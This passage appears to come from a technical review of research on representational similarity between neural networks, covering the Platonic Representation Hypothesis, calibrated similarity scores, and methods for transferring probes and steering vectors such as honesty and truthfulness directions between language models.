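No two separately trained models have exactly equal outputs, so we need an approximate version of the theorem. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows by counterexample that the obvious version is false.

1. Take a classifier whose output vectors all have length ρ, and in which the representation of each input lies closest to the output vector of its predicted label.
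2. Build a second classifier by shuffling which label gets which output vector. Move each input's representation so that it stands at the same angle to its label's new vector. Both classifiers now predict the same labels, but a truck may lie next to the cars in one and next to the horses in the other.
3. Increase ρ without changing the representations. Both classifiers become almost certain of the same labels, so the KL divergence between their predictions goes to 0, while the representations stay as different as before.

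In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that no linear map relates.

Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of shuffling in real image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one training run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, they lay between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was large, about 1.1, so this pair doesn't show that shuffling happens between models with nearly equal outputs.

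KL divergence gives little weight to improbable labels. If one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the KL divergence hardly changes, but the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. An alternative distance compares log-probabilities, each divided by a measure of how much it typically varies, so that unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 for every ρ. If it is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations (0 for a perfect match) is provably at most 2dε.

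The guarantee is too weak to use on a language model. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.00012, and even the two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart for it to be useful. In small artificial tasks, wider networks learned more similar outputs and representations, so similarity may be common in practice even though it isn't guaranteed.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

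In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge toward one shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or anything else. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the models' representations using mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

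Agreement was low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, which means that an image and its caption share an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. They would share about 0.1 neighbours by chance. The hypothesis is about the trend, though, and most of the later dispute has been over whether the trend is real.

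### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

CKA scores can depend on the models' width. With finitely many inputs, unrelated activations still correlate slightly by chance, and in CKA these correlations add up over the coordinates. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the inputs are paired at random, the average CKA is exactly √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective number of dimensions in which a model's activations vary. For 1,024 inputs and pure noise spread evenly over the coordinates, this average is about 0.11 if both models have 128 dimensions and 0.80 if both have 4,096. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so their baselines are lower, but they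 still differ from model to model. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, whichever models are compared.

Greater depth can raise a similarity score by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layers will match, so researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

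CKA stays exactly the same when we rotate or uniformly rescale a fixed set of activations, but this invariance doesn't prevent the width bias or the depth bias. The width bias comes from having too few inputs and the depth bias from choosing the best of many results, so both remain after we rotate or rescale the activations. For example, if two sets of noise have a CKA of 0.80, they still have a CKA of 0.80 after we rotate them.

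Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for all pairs of layers and keep the maximum, as usual.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer. Recompute all the scores and keep the maximum.
3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times. This shows how high the maximum gets when the pairing means nothing.
4. Pool the real maximum with the shuffled ones, and take the value τ that 5% of them exceed.
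5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real maximum, or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 becomes 0.17, and a perfect score stays at 1. Taking the maximum inside each shuffle matters because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best pair brings back part of the depth bias.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs are close together but not in how close they are. They therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge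 on shared local neighbourhoods.

### How local the neighbourhoods are

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which isn't very local. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 and enlarged the pool to 15 million images and captions, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, a photograph of a car and its caption may both have another car as their nearest neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a large pool, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's may be a caption about the same make. When they increased k with the pool size to always cover the nearest 1%, agreement stayed about the same.

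They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions did not close the gap. On a set of labelled photographs, they tried captions of up to 500 words, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250. The ranking of all pairwise distances then agreed only 51 to 58% as well between vision and language models as between two vision models. The trend also seems to have levelled off. Among the 55 language models they tested, the recent ones did not continue the rise when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the rise partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

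Shi and colleagues correctly object that enlarging the pool changes what the score measures, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are then much closer to it. In their own measurements, though, going from 256 to 16,384 images lowered the median agreement between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085, while copies of one language model trained from different seeds agreed about as well in the large pool as in the small one. A larger pool therefore doesn't lower the score for every pair of models. Vision and language models seem to agree at a coarse scale and much less at a fine one.

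### Whether global structure converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that comparing CKA with nearest-neighbour scores mixes up two differences. CKA is global and depends on distances, whereas nearest-neighbour scores are local and depend only on which inputs are nearest to each other. The paper adds a score meant to be global without depending on exact distances. The score connects all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links two models share. It also rose with ability after calibration.

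They then required the distances to match as well. One rule cut a shared neighbour's weight by about 60% if its distances in the two models differed by 10%. Under this rule, the nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the spanning-tree score kept 35%. Under a stricter rule, both kept about 6%, and their rise with model ability flattened out. They argue that models converge on relations between inputs, both near and far, and much less on distances.

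The evidence for relations between distant inputs is weak. Shi and colleagues pointed out in October that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the spanning-tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but without a clear trend.

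Their more important objection is to how Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA. The layers with the highest chance baseline tend to set the threshold τ, and these need not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a raw maximum of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, and a larger one has 0.6 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the smaller model ranks higher, even if the larger model's best layer has a low baseline and is the better match. They measured the correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models.

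| Family | Raw maximum over layers | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration never changed the sign of the trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows each cover only three model sizes, which would fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

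Preprocessing matters as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. Clipping single coordinates depends on the axes, so the whole procedure isn't invariant to rotation even though the final score is. Rotating a model's residual stream would change what the clipping removes, and might change the trend, even if every output stayed the same. Tests of a similarity score's invariance should therefore start from the raw activations.

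### What a high score shows about concepts and values

A score well above its permutation baseline is good evidence that two models organize the tested inputs in related ways, but it is harder to say how much they have in common. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no true scale to check against. Calibration gives each score a zero point, but its unit is still a convention, so a calibrated CKA of 0.3 doesn't mean the same as a calibrated neighbour score of 0.3.

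These scores are also averages, so they can be high even when two models differ in the one way we care about. Suppose a model's activations vary equally in 100 directions, and a second model shares 99 of them but has an unrelated direction in place of the last. Their CKA is 0.99. The score would be just as high if the missing direction represented whether the user is being deceived. That direction would probably also have less variance than average, which would bring the score even closer to 1.

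The choice of inputs also limits what a similarity score can show. Agreement on Wikipedia captions is no evidence about how two models represent threats or promises. To test whether they share a concept of deception, a researcher would need texts that differ only in whether somebody deceives, and enough of them to keep the score expected by chance low.

Even then, the result would be about concepts, not values. Two models can represent cruelty in the same way while one avoids it and the other doesn't. Preferences depend on what the later layers do with a representation, and none of these scores measures that. Models can also behave alike when their representations don't match, as in studies cited by Koepke and colleagues. Getting closer to a claim about values requires an intervention, such as transferring a direction from one model to the other and checking whether it has the same effect.

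## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

Before we can check whether a direction has the same effect in two models, we have to know which direction in the second model corresponds to it. A raw cosine can't tell us. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 residual coordinates and Gemma-3-12B has 3,840, so the cosine between their honesty vectors is undefined. If two models have equally many coordinates, we can compute the cosine, but it is arbitrary. Suppose both honesty vectors are (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 1. Rotating the second model's residual stream by 90 degrees changes none of its outputs but turns its vector into (0, 1), and the cosine is now 0. (Models trained from the same base are an exception, because further training mostly leaves the coordinates in place.)

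Researchers therefore run both models on the same texts and fit a map from one set of activations to the other. The texts should be neutral, meaning not chosen for the concept under test. If we fitted the map on honest and dishonest texts, a good fit would send the first model's average activation on each kind of text to the second model's. The map would then send the first model's mean difference to the second's by construction, so the transfer would not count as evidence.

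### Rotations and linear maps

Let X and Y be the two models' activations on the same texts, with one row per text and each column's mean subtracted. A Procrustes fit finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖².

1. Expand the square: ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so we want the largest possible trace.
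2. Write XᵀY as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations or reflections, and S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂, … that are never negative.
3. The trace is now the sum of sᵢzᵢᵢ, where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The best choice is Z = I, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

The usual alternative is ridge regression, which allows any matrix M but penalizes large entries. It minimizes ‖XM − Y‖² + α‖M‖², and the solution is M = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY.

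A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so directions carried from one model to another keep their cosines with each other. If the models have different widths, this holds only within the dimensions that the fit matches. A linear map preserves sums of vectors but can stretch some directions and shrink others. It also shrinks directions it predicts badly. For example, if one coordinate in each model has variance 1 and the two correlate at 0.5, the best prediction of either one from the other has a slope of 0.5. A vector along that coordinate is therefore a quarter of its original length after being mapped to the other model and back.

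The reverse regression is not the inverse of the forward one, and this matters because probes and steering vectors follow different transformation rules. A steering vector v is a displacement, so the forward map M takes it to vM. A probe w has to score the second model's activations y, so we first translate those back with a map N fitted in the reverse direction. The score is yNw, so the new probe is Nw. With a Procrustes fit, N is Qᵀ and the two rules give the same vector.

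### The best probe and the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both kinds of transfer on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all in their chat versions. They first asked which direction works best for each job inside a single model, using a family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

Δμ is the mean difference between the two classes of text, and Σ is the covariance within the classes. In an earlier example, the mean difference was (1, 1) and the variances were 1 and 9. Up to scale, the formula gives the discriminant probe, (1, 0.11), when λ = 0. It gives (1, 0.43) when λ = 5, the average variance, and approaches the mean difference when λ is very large.

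The same value of λ has very different effects in different models, so Sadeghi and Becker state λ in units of τ, the average variance of an activation coordinate. This variance is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Setting λ to 1 therefore means 100τ in Llama, close to the mean difference, but less than τ/4,000 in Gemma, at the opposite end of the family.

Steering strengths are also hard to carry from one model to another. Gemma's activations at the chosen layer have a length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 for Llama. Even when the researchers set the displacement to a tenth of the activation's length in each model, the side effects in Gemma were about 100 times larger. They therefore compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. Changing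 coordinates doesn't affect this measure, because it depends only on the model's outputs.

The concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. For the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, nearer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness steered the model well but was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60.

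For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and some directions between the two steered 27 to 56% better. But the probes used longer stretches of the reviews than the steering prompts did. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

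They repeated the comparison at ten depths. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering was at the best range for probing or further toward the mean difference. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer at all. This is a fairly weak condition, and the two ranges overlapped in five cases, but the pattern is what we would expect from Haufe's rule, which turns the discriminant probe back into the mean difference.

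### Transfer between three models

Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts to carry directions between models. They compared each carried probe and each carried mean difference with its counterpart from the target model. A third concept, "unknown", separates questions a model can answer from those it can't, based on the model's own attempts. The ranges below cover the six ordered pairs of models.

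| Concept | Carried probe: share of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5 | Carried mean difference: share of the target's own steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Unknown | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers decided in advance to call a role shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By those criteria, two cases are shared in both roles and one is shared only for probing. The other nine are inconclusive, mostly because steering kept between 50 and 80%.

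The comparison also depends on how probe performance is measured. AUROC can't go above 1, so a good probe can lose much of its separation between the classes with only a small drop in AUROC. If the scores follow bell curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 separates the two classes by 2.66 standard deviations. If transfer reduces that separation to 70% of its original value, the AUROC is still 0.91, and the probe keeps 86% of its original margin over chance. The carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79% of their separation. By that measure they beat steering in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 11 by AUROC. The result for "unknown" held in all six pairs on both scales.

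Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The twelve cases are also far from independent, because they come from only three models. Sadeghi and Becker call the advantage of probes a tendency, which seems about right.

Their evidence for the two transformation rules is much stronger. When they carried probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their margin over chance, compared with 86% to 91% under the correct rule. For steering vectors, the correct rule did better in all twelve cases. A Procrustes map, which they tried only for probes, did about as well as the ridge map in ten cases and worse in the two where they carried sentiment probes into Gemma.

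Even after a suitable map, a vector's cosine with the target model's own vector can be a poor predictor of how well it steers. The sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector, but they achieved 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's vector apparently lies in directions that have little to do with sentiment.

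### Rotations between independently trained models

The three models above differ in architecture and training data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) instead compares models that differ only in their random starting weights. It uses two sets of models, one of tiny transformers that check brackets and one of nine public copies of Pythia-70m.

McCann trained an SAE on one copy of Pythia and applied it to the others. In the deeper layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess would. After a Procrustes rotation fitted on one batch of text, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

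The fitted rotations looked random. McCann measured the distance ‖R − I‖ between each rotation R and the identity matrix I, and found an average of 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The square of this distance is 2 × 512 minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, so those entries average about 0, and coordinate 17 in one copy has no special relation to coordinate 17 in another. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single training run, the distance was only 16.8, which implies an average diagonal entry of 0.72.

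McCann also found that the rotations' eigenvalues match those of random rotations, and concluded that the copies' coordinate systems are uniform random draws. This conclusion is stronger than the tests can support, because they weight all 512 directions equally. Activations vary mostly in a few directions, and noise may largely determine the fit in the others. That part of the rotation would then look random however the models were related.

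Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the copies share features. In the bracket models, the SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance of pure noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so a rotation that lines up the main directions of variation could be enough for good reconstruction. A better test is whether the same SAE latents are active on the same tokens. In Pythia, the rotation clearly improved this match but left it far from perfect. The average correlation across copies was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

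McCann describes the copies as computing the same function up to a rotation. If they were exact rewrites of each other, a component's importance in one copy would predict its importance in another. In the bracket models, those importances correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, even after the best alignment of the models' weights.

McCann tested steering vectors only without the rotation. When added unchanged to another copy of Pythia, the vectors changed its predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed those of the copy they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure was KL divergence, which is never negative and so can't show that an effect has reversed.

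### Dictionaries that match too well

One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with the others. The decoder directions of SAEs trained separately on the copies of Pythia matched without any rotation. The average cosine between a direction and its closest counterpart in the other dictionary was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders are aligned and only the encoders read from a rotated frame.

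This can't be the whole explanation, because a decoder's directions have to add up to the activations of its own model. If one copy's activations are a rotated version of another's, its decoder directions should be rotated too. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 directions would have a cosine of roughly 0.16.

Shared starting weights could explain the high cosines. Suppose both SAEs start from the same random directions, and training moves each direction by a third of its length, in unrelated ways for the two models. The cosine between the two trained directions is then 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.9, even if the models have nothing in common. McCann doesn't report the SAEs' random seeds or compare the trained dictionaries with untrained ones, so we can't tell whether this happened.

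Other results make this explanation likely. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same activations of a single Pythia model, but with different seeds, shared only 42% of their features. Their test was stricter, but it would still be surprising if SAEs for two different models matched better than SAEs for the same model. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different seeds would settle the question. Until then, a cosine of 0.9 between unrotated dictionaries isn't evidence of shared features.

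### How flexible the map should be

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted rotations to words instead of texts. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. To get this direction, they multiplied the word's output vector by the transposed Jacobian of the later layers, averaged over many contexts.

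Such a direction transforms like a probe, but Murphy and Brostow add it to activations like a steering vector. They justify this by noting that normalization in transformers limits changes of the residual coordinates to those under which probes and steering vectors transform the same way.

Researchers fitted a rotation on 6,000 words for each of 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. They then used it to carry steering vectors for 300 other words to the target model and checked the side effects. For example, steering toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Across 2,499 other words, the side effects of the carried vector and of the target model's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones. Ridge regression, a more flexible map, reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high.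 The researchers closed most of the gap by also rescaling the main directions of variation, using only each model's own covariance.

The rotations even worked between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow transferred the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images as input. When they added the vector to the image patches of a dog photo, Qwen identified the animal as an elephant. When they steered only one half of a two-part picture, Qwen named the new object in that half and not the other 92% of the time.

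Which of the two maps worked better depended on the steering strength. At the lower of two strengths, ridge regression changed Qwen's answer in 85% of tests and the rotation in 72%. At the higher strength, the rotation reached 87%, while the results for ridge regression got worse.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) found that the rotation worked far better than linear regression. They started from a labelled SAE dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and used 500,000 texts to map its concepts into other models. In one test, they looked for the Llama neuron that responds to a given concept. The rotation usually ranked the right neuron first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 is perfect), while linear regression scored 0.03, barely above the 0.015 expected by chance. When they steered several Llama layers at once, the rotation produced 85% of the possible increase in text about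 the concept, compared with 7% for linear regression and 2% for random directions.

More data made linear regression worse at finding neurons, so overfitting is probably not the only reason it did poorly. Regression weights correct for correlations between features, as probe weights do, so a neuron can be active whenever a concept is present and still have a small weight for it. Rotating an MLP's neurons doesn't preserve the model's function, so the rotation's success in this test can't come from a symmetry of the network. It more likely comes from restricting the fit.

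### Comparing relations instead of directions

A researcher who has vectors for the same 1,000 concepts in two models can also compare the models without fitting a map. She computes the cosine between each pair of vectors within each model, then compares the two tables of cosines. Rotating either model's residual stream changes neither table.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built such a collection in *From Stories to Features*. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, language models wrote 1,000 matched stories for each side. The vector for a pair is the difference between the average activations on its two sets of stories. The researchers extracted these vectors from six models in three families and report that the relations among them recur across models. However, the vectors promote mostly different words in different models. For the same concept,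 two models' lists of the top 20 words had an average overlap of 0.028, where 1 means identical lists and 0.001 is the overlap expected by chance.

Part of the agreement may come from the stories, which were the same for every model. Word counts alone could tell the two sides of a typical pair apart, with a median AUROC of 0.986, so vectors of word counts might show many of the same relations. Murphy and Brostow did a similar check on their word directions. Across families of language models, the relations among 1,456 words had a CKA of 0.78, and it was still 0.72 after they removed what simple word co-occurrence statistics could predict.

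Comparing concept vectors between models also requires enough text. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors built from 8 stories per side classified new stories fairly well, but two such vectors for the same concept in the same model had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity was above 0.9. When vectors are built from only a few examples, noise alone can make concepts that two models share look different.

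### Controls for a transfer experiment

A linear map, like CCA, can fit randomly paired activations perfectly if there are more coordinates than texts. A rotation can't, because it must preserve lengths and angles, but it can still produce some agreement between random pairs. Researchers therefore need several controls.

| Control | Problem it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test on concepts left out of the fit | The map has memorized its examples | Murphy and Brostow's 300 test words share no stem with the 6,000 fitted words |
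| Shuffle the pairs, then refit | Any map of this kind would find some similarity | Murphy and Brostow's rotations reached a similarity of 0.77 with the real pairs and 0.40 with shuffled ones |
| Steer with a random direction at equal side effect | Any push would change the behaviour | In Llama, Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" vector turned 44% of uncertain errors into "I don't know", a random one 7% |
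| Carry over simple word vectors | Shared word statistics explain the transfer | In Qwen3-VL, these changed the answer in 51% of tests, against 74% for Murphy and Brostow's directions limited to as many dimensions |
| Compare with the target's own vector | The yardstick is too easy to match | See below |

The last control can change the conclusion. Murphy and Brostow carried word directions from language models into image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The rotation had 84% of the effect of the best linear map, but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction for the same object. The linear map had only 27%. About two thirds of the effect extended to related classes, so the carried vector for one breed of dog would mostly promote dogs in general.

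A failed transfer needs controls as well. If the map predicts activations badly on texts about the concept, it may not have preserved the direction. A researcher can measure the map's fit on such texts without using their labels, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

### What a successful transfer shows about values

If an honesty vector mapped from one model to another makes the second model more honest, and the controls hold up, then both models have a direction that affects honesty, and the map matches the two directions. The transfer doesn't show that the models are equally honest. The vector could have the same effect in both even if one lied constantly and the other never did.

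Probes for the "unknown" concept transferred well between models, but the sets of questions the models couldn't answer matched only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.56 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The transferred probe detected the same kind of state in each model, although not always on the same questions.

Carrying a probe over doesn't let us compare two models' average levels of a trait either, because fitting the map removes the difference. Both kinds of map send the first model's average activation on neutral text to the second model's. Suppose the second model's activations are shifted toward deception on every text, including the neutral ones. The map's constant term includes that shift, so the carried probe gives both models the same average score. For the same reason, a developer who reuses a lie detector from another model has to set a new alarm threshold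 using examples from the new model.

To find out which of two models is more honest, a researcher has to measure how often each lies without steering.
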